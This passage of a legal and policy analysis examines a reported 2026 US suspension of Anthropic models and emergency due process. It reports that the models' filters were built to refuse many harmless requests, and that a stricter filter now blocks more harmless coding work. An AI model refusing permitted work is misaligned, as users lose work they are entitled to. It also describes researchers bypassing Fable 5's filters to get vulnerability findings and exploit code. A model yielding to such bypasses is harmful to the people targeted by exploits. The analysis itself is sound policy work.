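- **Friday 26 June.** Lutnick allowed certain partners to use Mythos 5 again.
- **Tuesday 30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The two sides also disagreed over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed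 us* (2026), the White House first threatened export controls over that company, a couple of weeks before the shutdown. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off the telecommunications company without needing a threat.

### What had Amazon found?

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

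Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its claim is specific and anyone with Amazon's report could check it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 security executives and experts soon signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Officials described something much worse. In the account given by Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. The government has not published evidence for this. Officials did have the National Security Agency (NSA) look at Amazon's findings before they acted, so they weren't relying only on a competitor's phone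 call. (Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, which makes a commercial motive less likely.)

The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), criticises Anthropic for calling its models exceptionally dangerous and then playing down a bypass of their filters because other models could do the same things. Both claims can be true if the bypass let through only the mildest blocked requests. Anthropic had set Fable's filters to refuse many harmless requests so that a small failure would not expose the dangerous abilities. But on 12 June officials could not know whether someone would push the same method further, and Anthropic's warnings gave them reason to fear it.

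### What did Anthropic hear before the letter?

The White House and Anthropic disagree about what happened, and nearly all of their accounts come from anonymous sources. In POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official describes "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic denies that there was any begging and says the company got a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

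In both accounts, officials and Anthropic spoke by phone before the letter. The officials wanted the model taken down, and Anthropic did not agree. The officials themselves say that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information. The calls gave Anthropic about four hours' warning and Amodei a chance to argue that the bypass was narrow.

Amodei had to argue partly by guesswork. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic could say only that it had reviewed a report "that we believe is the basis" of the order. The government had given the company verbal evidence but nothing in writing. If officials were also worried about China and the partner list, Amodei's defence of the filters answered only part of their concern.

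### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a private letter in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly, for example to stop a chip maker from supplying a particular Chinese customer. The department keeps them private because a public letter could warn the customer or reveal what US intelligence knows. The June letter was broader than earlier ones.

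Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers that Lutnick cited:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

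The first objection is that using a hosted model is not an export. A user abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

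For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the idea of a deemed export, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for applying this to a chatbot. A rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. It finds this weak because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work back from the program to its source code.

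Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a single answer from the model could itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. That argument avoids the question of whether access is a release. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help develop.

The second objection is that the letter goes further than the military intelligence rule, which applies only to listed countries. Lutnick required a licence for every foreign national anywhere, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear of foreign military use a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

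Representative Sam Liccardo and three other members of Congress (2026), a group with two members from each party, also questioned the procedure in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2) sets out for identifying an emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it had skipped that process.

Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". The objection about remote access seems the stronger of the two, because it would defeat the order even for users in China.

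### A customer sues

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It built its product with Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block on its enforcement. The company argued that it could never regain the ground it was losing to competitors. Its suit claimed that the department had exceeded its powers, and that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic controls.

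Lutnick withdrew the controls seven days later, before the court had decided whether they were lawful, and no ruling appears to have followed. Courts often dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone. Legion could argue against dismissal, because the department has reserved the right to impose the controls again.

Anthropic did not join the suit. It was negotiating with the department every day and publicly thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership". A company in that position has good reason not to sue, even if its legal arguments are strong.

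### The partner exemption

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick exempted the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline.

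The government was now deciding access organisation by organisation. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that the list of approved organisations could change "at any time". The reported passages contain no criteria for inclusion. A hospital that had lost access could therefore learn that others had regained it without knowing how to qualify.

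The exemption also casts doubt on the scope of the original order. Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's filters, but the partners using Mythos 5 were allowed to do security work without most of those filters, so the bypass was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from a vetted American software company. Concern about Chinese access could justify removing a suspect foreign partner, or even pausing all foreign partners, but the trusted US partners also lost the model for two weeks.

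Anthropic's other models stayed online, so partners that still had the older Mythos Preview could presumably return to it. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the new models while it was evaluating them, and it could not continue that work on an older model.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's first changes to Fable's safeguards did not satisfy the government's testers. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA asked for more changes, and that the heads of several agencies then approved the result one after another (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The final version includes a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

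Anthropic made three commitments in return for the withdrawal. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them from the letter of 30 June: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more concrete announcement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of significant bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this was a continuation of testing arrangements that were almost two years old.

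The precise terms are still secret. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for bringing them back and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Not all foreign Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 back at once. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about them, although the law no longer required a licence.

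Personal relations seem to have mattered. Lutnick addressed the June letters lifting the controls to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown instead of Amodei, and Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) credits Brown with repairing the relationship. A smaller developer without a co-founder who could call cabinet members might have waited longer.

### The suspension and the usual safeguards

| Safeguard | What happened |
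|---|---|
| Notice | A few hours by phone for Anthropic; none for its customers |
| Reasons | Legal grounds and a general risk, without the facts behind them |
| Hearing | Phone calls before the letter and technical meetings afterwards |
| Narrow scope | Two models, but every foreign national in the world |
| Expiry | None |
| Appeal | A procedure for licence applications; no appeal that either side has described |
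| Publication | A private letter, which journalists obtained within days |

Reporters who saw the letter described its reasons differently. The Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) gives that risk as Lutnick's reason, while the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says the letter gave no basis for the restrictions. These descriptions would both be accurate if the letter named a danger the law recognises but did not explain why these models pose it. Without that explanation, Anthropic could not correct a factual mistake in the reasoning.

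Officials had a good argument for withholding the details of the bypass from the public, because a description would have helped attackers repeat it. That argument doesn't justify withholding them from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem and already had Amazon's report. It also doesn't explain why the government kept the legal basis private. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and no resulting harm has come to light.

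The order was too wide in scope, but it was also too narrow for the government's purpose because it formally left American users alone. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal. If that is accurate, the department used a rule about foreigners to stop everyone from using the models. An order that openly covered all users would have needed a different legal basis, and ten days earlier an executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

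The suspension had no expiry date, so the models stayed offline until the government was satisfied. The licence procedure was little help, because export licences commonly take weeks or longer. The department moved fast by that standard, granting the partner exemption after two weeks, and its spokesman defended that time as diligent work. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

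### Would another day have helped?

Nobody tried it, so what follows is inference. If officials had shared their evidence on Friday afternoon, the NSA, CAISI and Anthropic could have spent the next 24 hours trying Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and other models. That would probably have been enough time for a joint first test, since Anthropic said on Friday night that it had already confirmed that other models had the same abilities.

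If the testers had agreed that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, shutting down Fable would have looked much less useful, because attackers could switch models. The government might then have left Mythos 5 with the vetted US partners and asked Anthropic to send more of Fable's coding requests to Opus 4.8 while it built a better filter. That is close to where the two sides ended up. But if the testers had extended the bypass to something serious, there would have been evidence for the shutdown, and Anthropic would have found it harder to object.

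A day would not have been enough to finish the repair, since the testers rejected Anthropic's first changes. It might not have restored trust either. Several officials complained less about the bypass than about what they saw as Anthropic's failure to take it seriously, and the dispute over the South Korean company would have remained.

The extra day would have carried some risk. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Axios reports that at least five other companies had called officials with concerns, so Amazon's researchers may not have been the only people who knew a way past the filters. Anthropic knew of no bypass that had led to harm. Officials who considered the risk too great could have suspended Fable on Friday and examined the evidence with Anthropic on Saturday. Technical talks began almost immediately but had stalled by the following Tuesday. The controls were still in place,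 and no deadline required the government to decide whether to keep them.

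## Does an emergency justify deciding first and hearing people later?

US courts often let officials act before a hearing when waiting would be dangerous, but the officials usually need some evidence beforehand and must offer a hearing soon afterwards. Judges set these limits in disputes over poultry, coal mines, a racehorse and a bank, long before anyone could suspend an AI model. Scholars of emergency power disagree about whether officials under pressure decide better when rules bind them.

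### What courts weigh

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid the federal government and the states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts generally decide how much process is due by using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court opinion reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that the agency already had enough evidence. When the government ended his benefits that summer, he sued, arguing that it owed him a hearing before the payments stopped.

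The Court weighed three factors:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong decision, and how much a further safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. The public interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

Eldridge lost by six votes to two. A claimant who won later would receive the missed payments, so the only loss was the income during the wait. The wait lasted over a year, and the Court admitted that the hardship could be significant, but it expected most claimants to have some other support. The agency also relied mainly on doctors' written reports, and a hearing does less to prevent errors in assessing those than in judging whether a witness is honest.

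Before the payments stopped, Eldridge also knew the reasons, could read his whole file and could reply in writing. The Court let the government postpone only the oral hearing.

Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a full hearing before officials could end welfare payments, because a family on welfare might have nothing to live on while it waited. The two cases differ mainly in whether a later decision can undo the harm. A hospital that loses access to an AI model in the middle of a repair is closer to the family on welfare, since restoring access later can't undo the days intruders spent in its network. But the public interest is also greater than in a benefits case, because an impostor with a strong model can do far more damage than a recovered patient who draws a few extra payments.

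The Court's test weighs delay against error, much like the earlier formula for the length of a review, but judges put no numbers into it. Doing so would be hard. Even in a programme with millions of recipients, the two sides offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%. The 58.6% rate covered only cases that claimants had appealed to a hearing, while the 3.3% rate covered decisions overall. Neither measures mistakes well, since some people with good claims never appeal and others win with evidence the agency had not seen.

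The value of a hearing also depends on the question being decided. An exchange of letters can settle whether a testing firm holds a valid accreditation, because documents can show it. A hearing is more useful for deciding whether a firm is secretly working for a foreign intelligence service, because the answer depends on whom to believe.

### Acting before the hearing

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage company so they could destroy it as unfit to eat. The company refused, saying that the poultry was sound and would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). It reasoned that guarding the barrels until a hearing would cost money and might fail, and that lawmakers could reasonably decide that inspectors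 need not wait.

The owner's protection was that it could sue afterwards, and the people who destroyed the poultry would then have to prove to a jury that it had been unfit. The company's lawyer objected that the evidence would be gone by then. Putting the burden of proof on the inspectors partly answers this objection, because an inspector who keeps no sample may lose the case. That burden also gives officials a reason to record what they know before they act.

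The inspectors had also shut down the company's whole business until it handed over the barrels. The Court called this arbitrary and indefensible, although the company had stopped arguing the point and the ruling does not depend on it. The June 2026 suspension of Mythos 5 over a bypass in Fable 5 is open to a similar objection.

Congress set out a fuller procedure in a 1977 law on surface mining. Five years earlier, a dam made of coal waste had collapsed at Buffalo Creek in West Virginia, killing 124 people. The law required the Interior Department to stop a mining operation at once if it broke the rules and put the public in immediate danger or threatened serious environmental harm. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) after mining companies challenged it.

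The judges relied partly on Congress's definition of danger, written before any particular mine was at issue. A danger was imminent if people outside the mine could reasonably expect substantial physical harm before the company could fix the fault. If the possible harm was death or serious injury, an inspector had to ask whether a rational person would stay exposed to the danger for the time the repair would take.

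The company's chances to object came in stages:

- It could ask for temporary relief immediately, and the department had to answer within five days. A court could review a refusal.
- The order expired after 30 days unless officials had held a public hearing at or near the mine.
- The company could also have a full hearing with evidence, and then go to court.

A lower court had found five days too slow and ordered the department to answer within 24 hours. The Supreme Court reversed that order because nobody had shown that officials were taking all five days or that they could answer in one. Judges will therefore strike down a delay that makes the hearing useless, but they are reluctant to set the timetable themselves.

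One mining company suffered significant losses before three stop orders against it were overturned on appeal. The Court took the reversals as a sign that the review worked, and added that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result. This is only partly convincing, because overturning a bad order prevents further losses, but the company still bears the losses from the days its mine was idle.

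### How soon must the hearing follow?

On 22 June 1976 a horse trained by John Barchi finished second in a harness race in New York, and a test found a drug in its system. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. Officials suspended him for 15 days from 10 July. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they could suspend him without a formal hearing first, because the drug test and a rule presuming the trainer to be at least careless gave them probable cause. Barchi had also received 16 days' notice and several chances to tell investigators his side.

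The Court still held the suspension unconstitutional. New York law set no deadline for the later hearing and gave officials 30 days after it to decide, so Barchi could easily have served all 15 days before anyone ruled on his case. The Court also saw little reason for the state to delay once the suspension had removed whatever danger he posed.

The time allowed for a hearing thus depends on how long the measure lasts. Even a fair appeal against the loss of a model has the same defect as Barchi's hearing if it outlasts the head start.

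Nine years later, in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a much longer wait. A grand jury had indicted the president of an Iowa bank for making false statements, and the corporation, which insures bank deposits, suspended him. By law it had to hold a hearing within 30 days of his request and decide within another 60. The Court unanimously upheld this 90-day limit after considering how much the delay hurt him, why the government needed it, and how likely the first decision was to be wrong.

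The indictment seems to have mattered most, because a grand jury independent of the banking agency had already found probable cause, so a baseless suspension was unlikely. The Court also warned that "excessive haste" could harm the suspended person. An agency that has to rule before it understands the case will probably leave the suspension in place to be safe.

The law originally provided no hearing before or after a suspension. A court struck down that version in 1976, and two years later Congress added the hearing and a standard for deciding who posed a threat. The hearing does not seem to have slowed the agency much. It scheduled Mallen's for 19 days after he requested it.

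| Case | Emergency measure | Evidence beforehand | Later hearing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *North American Cold Storage* | Destroying food | An inspector's judgement | A lawsuit, with the burden of proof on the officials | Upheld |
| *Hodel* | Stopping a mine | An inspection under written criteria | An answer on temporary relief in 5 days; the order lapses after 30 without a public hearing | Upheld |
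| *Barchi* | Suspending a trainer for 15 days | A drug test | No fixed date, then up to 30 days to decide | Suspension unlawful |
| *Mallen* | Suspending a bank officer | A grand jury's indictment | A decision within 90 days of the request | Upheld |

Independent bodies like grand juries rarely review the evidence behind an access decision. A developer that withdraws access often relies on its own monitoring, and a government may rely on a tip from a competitor. Under the reasoning in *Mallen*, a hearing should come sooner when the evidence is weaker and less independent.

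### Can the government keep its evidence secret?

A hearing is of little use to someone who doesn't know the case against them. In national-security cases, the government often says it can't explain its case because the evidence is classified.

In the leading case on this question, Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four firms developing wind farms in Oregon, near a naval installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions, restricted the company's access to the sites and stopped construction. The president then ordered Ralls to sell. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had violated due process by not giving Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond.

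*Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014) reports that no federal court had previously considered how due process applies to the committee's reviews. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's final decision on a purchase, but the law firm Wiley Rein explains that the judges found they could still review the procedure that led to it.

The ruling doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. The D.C. Circuit did not require the president to disclose his thinking on sensitive questions, and it let the government withhold classified evidence. If all the important evidence is classified, a company may receive the public documents and still not learn why it lost. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, has said that in such cases an agency should give the person some sense of the classified evidence, for example in an unclassified summary. The D.C. Circuit takes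 the opposite position.

Under *Ralls*, the government cannot treat a whole file as secret just because part of it is. In June 2026 officials gave Anthropic no written evidence, classified or unclassified, before the shutdown. A court following *Ralls* would probably have asked them to separate the classified evidence from the rest.

The case also helps people who want to challenge short emergency orders. The committee's order was in force for only 57 days before the president's order replaced it, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. The D.C. Circuit heard the complaint anyway. Its rule of thumb is that agency measures lasting less than two years are too short to litigate to the end. A challenger must also show that it reasonably expects the same thing to happen to it again, and Ralls could show this because it planned more purchases of this kind.

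Other security decisions involve less process. According to a D.C. Circuit opinion on FindLaw, when the State Department designates a foreign terrorist organisation, the statute provides for no adversary hearing and only limited court review afterwards. Designation makes it a crime to knowingly support the organisation.

Security clearances are a closer comparison, because they too control who may use something valuable and dangerous. GAO reported in 1993 that agencies usually suspend an employee's access while they look into unfavourable information, but give notice, reasons and a chance to appeal before they revoke it permanently. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) explains that an employee doesn't own a clearance, so courts require little more than notice and an opportunity to respond, and the written explanation need only be as detailed as national security permits.

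Suspending access quickly and revoking it slowly would suit many decisions. But the suspension can drag on while the agency investigates, because agencies have few reasons to hurry once the person no longer has access.

### These rules bind governments, not developers

The due-process clauses apply only to government action. Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies, so an applicant they refuse cannot rely on *Eldridge* or *Barchi* against them. The applicant may have rights under a contract, but the developer usually writes the contract.

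The due process clauses do apply when a government department takes a model away, but not everyone can use them. Barchi had a property interest in his licence because New York could suspend it only after showing that the horse had been drugged and that he was at least negligent. A customer whose contract lets the developer end access at will has a weaker claim, and an applicant who never had access has an even weaker one. Foreign organisations without property or a presence in the United States generally can't invoke the clauses, which would exclude some foreign hospitals and power companies that depend on American models.

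The courts' limits are hardest to apply to decisions that a developer and the government make together. Courts sometimes treat a private company's act as the government's own, mainly when officials dictated it or strongly pushed for it. Government help in reviewing applications for Anthropic's highest access level probably isn't enough for that. A developer could still adopt the limits voluntarily without losing much speed, because the courts designed them for cases in which officials had to act first.

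### Three laws with different clocks

Congress and the federal courts have also written rules that let someone act first and face a check later. The three below differ most in what happens if nobody acts after the first step.

| | Who may act first | Later check | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency surveillance | The attorney general | An application to a special court within 7 days | The surveillance must stop |
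| Temporary restraining order without notice | A judge, at one party's request | A hearing as early as possible | The order expires within 14 days |
| Good-cause exception | The agency making a rule | A lawsuit, and comments if the agency asks for them | The rule stays in force |

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government normally needs a court order to tap the communications of a suspected foreign agent. In an emergency that leaves no time to get one, the attorney general can approve the surveillance first if the facts would justify an order. The attorney general must have a judge informed at the time of approval and apply for the order within seven days. If the court refuses, the government must stop and generally may not use what it has collected, except where there is a threat of death or serious injury.

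The risk of losing the information gives officials a reason to prepare a proper case before they start. An independent judge checks the decision, but without ever hearing from the target. The deadline has also grown, from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can order someone to stop an activity without hearing them, by issuing a temporary restraining order. The party asking for the order must show with specific facts, under oath, that it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side could be heard. Its lawyer must certify what they did to notify the other side, or why the court should not require notice. The judge writes down the reasons for the order and the hour it was issued.

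The order lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period if there is good cause, or for longer if the other side agrees. The person under the order can ask the court to lift it after giving two days' notice, or less if the judge allows. A private party that asks for such an order normally has to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, but the federal government doesn't have to.

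Under the good-cause exception, a federal agency can skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must publish that finding with brief reasons. Agencies often invite comments after such a rule takes effect, but the exception sets no deadline for answering them. GAO's 2012 study found that between 2003 and 2010 agencies issued about 35% of major rules without first publishing a draft. In its sample, agencies asked for comments on 77 of 123 such rules and did not always respond to the comments they received.

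Courts enforce limits on the emergency exception. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), judges threw out an emergency rule whose main effect was to keep one engine maker in business. They are more lenient when security is at stake. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), they accepted a rule on revoking pilots' licences that the government had issued without first inviting public comment, 16 months after the attacks of September 2001. The threat was real, but the government had time for several consultations in those 16 months.

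If an emergency rule has no end date, those who object to it have to sue or keep complaining to get it removed, while the agency can keep it in place by doing nothing. Under the other two laws, the party that wants the measure to continue has to go back to a judge.

### Do officials decide better with rules or without?

The best-known theories of emergency power date from the years after September 2001. Most of them deal with detention, surveillance and war, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a decision about software.

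Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should defer to the executive during an emergency. Every government trades some liberty for security, and a new threat changes the sensible balance between them. The executive can act quickly, keep secrets and gather information that courts lack, and ordinary rules were written for normal conditions. Posner and Vermeule accept that the executive makes mistakes, but they argue that judges can't reliably identify them at the time, so strict review would block useful measures along with harmful ones.

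They also argue that although fear may distort officials' judgement, judges live through the same emergency and may be just as frightened. They do not think that emergency powers accumulate from one crisis to the next, because in American history courts and legislatures have usually reasserted themselves once the danger receded.

Posner and Vermeule's argument depends on the executive knowing more than anyone who might check its work. That is plausible for a terrorist plot. But when the emergency is a software flaw, the developer and a handful of outside researchers may understand the flaw better than any official does, and the government's advantage is limited to things like foreign intelligence. In that case, secrecy cuts officials off from the people who could correct them, a problem Posner and Vermeule do not emphasise.

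Stephen Holmes replies in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) with the example of a hospital emergency room. The staff have very little time and a mistake can kill, but they still follow protocols they have practised, because people under stress forget obvious things. Checking a patient's identity and blood type before a transfusion takes seconds and prevents an irreversible error.

Holmes also disputes the idea of a simple trade between liberty and security. Officials who escape scrutiny may pursue the wrong suspect or threat, which takes effort away from other work. Removing a check can therefore reduce security as well as liberty.

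The hospital example supports quick checks better than long consultations. Hospital protocols work because they are short, doctors and nurses helped write them, and the same emergencies come back every week. A two-minute check that a company's registration is genuine has all three features. Because a month of public consultation has none of them, Holmes's argument gives little reason to insist on one during a crisis, though it gives a good reason to consult people when writing the protocol.

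In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry objects to the claim that citizens must stop deliberating when danger comes and leave everything to a leader. Her argument centres on preparation. Someone who has learned CPR can begin within seconds because they have already thought about what to do and practised it until it became a habit. Her other examples are disaster-aid agreements among Canadian communities, Switzerland's shelter system, and the constitutional rule that Congress must declare war.

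The last example differs from the others because Congress is supposed to deliberate about the particular war at the time, however much it has prepared. Scarry thus does not think habit can replace every decision, and she wants more people to take part in the gravest ones. Compared with Holmes, she cares less about expert staff and more about whether ordinary people share in both the planning and the ability to act. By her reasoning, a hospital should help decide in advance what counts as an emergency, and should also have an account that it has tested.

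Bruce Ackerman, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), accepts that a government needs extraordinary powers after a major attack, and focuses on ensuring that they end. He proposes letting the executive act alone for a week or two. The powers would then lapse unless a majority of the legislature voted to keep them for two months. Another two months would need 60% of the votes, the next two 70%, and every later extension 80%. A growing minority could therefore end the emergency without winning an election. The government would also compensate innocent people it had detained, and opposition parties would control the committees that oversee the emergency.

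The early votes would probably stop very little. In October 2001 the House of Representatives passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, by 357 votes to 66, and the Senate passed it by 98 to 1, both majorities of more than 80%. But in December 2005 the House approved an extension by only 251 to 174, or 59%, which would have failed on Ackerman's scale. The comparison is loose because the Act was ordinary legislation and not a declared emergency, but it suggests that the rising thresholds would have most effect after the first fear has faded.

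Oren Gross takes the opposite approach in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) and would rather leave the law as it is. If lawmakers or judges stretch the law to cover each emergency, the stretched version remains available for the next one. Under Gross's proposal, an official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, but must admit it openly. The public then decides what follows. A legislature can pass a law protecting the official, a jury can acquit, or the courts can impose the usual punishment. Since officials can't know the outcome in advance, they should break the law only when they are very sure that it is necessary.

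The Chicago inspectors were in a somewhat similar position, because they destroyed food at their own risk and had to justify it to a jury later. But the city had authorised them to do it, whereas Gross's proposal needs officials who admit they have no authority. Few have a reason to admit this when a lawyer can find them a plausible statute, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two statutes. The public may also forgive an official too readily if those who suffered are foreign or unpopular.

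### A danger that does not end

Most of these theories assume that an emergency begins and ends. But software flaws and capable models will exist as long as people use computers, and there could be a reason for urgency in almost any week.

Posner and Vermeule's case for deference to the executive is strongest in the first days of an emergency, when judges know least, and they expect courts to become more assertive as time passes. Their argument has a serious problem if a new flaw or model appears every month, because the executive can then keep announcing new emergencies, and each one returns courts to the point where judges know least.

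Frequent emergencies are an even bigger problem for Gross's approach. One open violation of the law may be an exception, but officials who need forgiveness every few weeks in effect have a new power that nobody has enacted. If the public keeps approving, the legislature should write that power into law.

Holmes's and Scarry's arguments are stronger if the danger lasts, because staff can learn from repeated emergencies which checks matter and use the quiet weeks in between to plan. But routines can become outdated. A protocol written when only a few companies had a strong model may make little sense once anyone can download one, so someone has to revise it on a schedule.

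Ackerman's scale would end the extraordinary powers even if the danger remained. He intends this because he thinks a government facing a permanent threat should deal with it through ordinary law. But a minority could end a useful power too soon.

The seven-day limit on emergency surveillance applies to each tap, not to the threat of espionage in general, so the target doesn't have to wait for spying to end, nor does the government have to prove that it has. A time limit on each suspension of an AI model would likewise avoid any argument about when the cyber danger as a whole has passed.

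### A case the rules did not foresee

Posner and Vermeule have a good argument when something happens that nobody planned for, because an executive with broad discretion can respond without first finding a rule that fits. But officials can misunderstand a new technology as easily as anyone else, and having discretion doesn't give them the knowledge they lack.

When an unforeseen, urgent danger truly falls outside the law, Gross would have officials say so, which is arguably the most honest answer. Stretching an existing rule instead, as officials seem to have done with the export rules in June 2026, hides the real decision and the question of whether anyone had given them the power to make it.

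New situations are a problem for Holmes's argument. A protocol for blood transfusions doesn't help with an unknown poison, and a team that carefully follows the wrong protocol can still do harm. Holmes could reply that some rules apply whatever the danger is, such as getting a second opinion or recording the reasons for departing from the usual steps. Scarry's mutual-aid agreements are similar, because communities promise to help one another without knowing whether the next disaster will be a fire or a flood.

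Ackerman's plan sets who must approve emergency powers and how long the approval lasts, so it doesn't require anyone to predict the danger either. It does require a trigger, and he wrote it for a large terrorist attack that everyone can see. But a report that someone has bypassed a model's filters may reach only a few officials, who would then decide on their own whether an emergency exists.

How much weight to give the unforeseen case depends on how common it is. Stolen keys, a failed identity check and a hospital that applies in the middle of an attack are predictable, so a developer can write rules for them now. A model that suddenly does something no earlier model could do may present a new kind of case. Officials and developers have an interest in describing predictable cases as new, because that excuses the lack of a rule. They could be required to write down which existing rule they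 considered and why it didn't fit, which would take them a few minutes and make that excuse easier to test at the later hearing.

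## Which safeguards can be kept when a decision must be fast?

When an access decision is urgent, a developer loses only two of the usual safeguards: consultation about the particular case, and a full hearing before the decision takes effect. It can do the work for the others in advance, in the minutes before it decides, or soon afterwards. The table sorts the remaining safeguards by when the work happens. The times are rough estimates for a single decision.

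| When | Safeguard | Time it adds | Error it catches | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Published criteria | None during the emergency; weeks to write | Choosing by acquaintance or whim | Out of date, or unfair to a group nobody consulted |
| Before | Reviewers on duty | None; the cost is staff | Refusal by default because nobody is at work | Too few people on a busy weekend |
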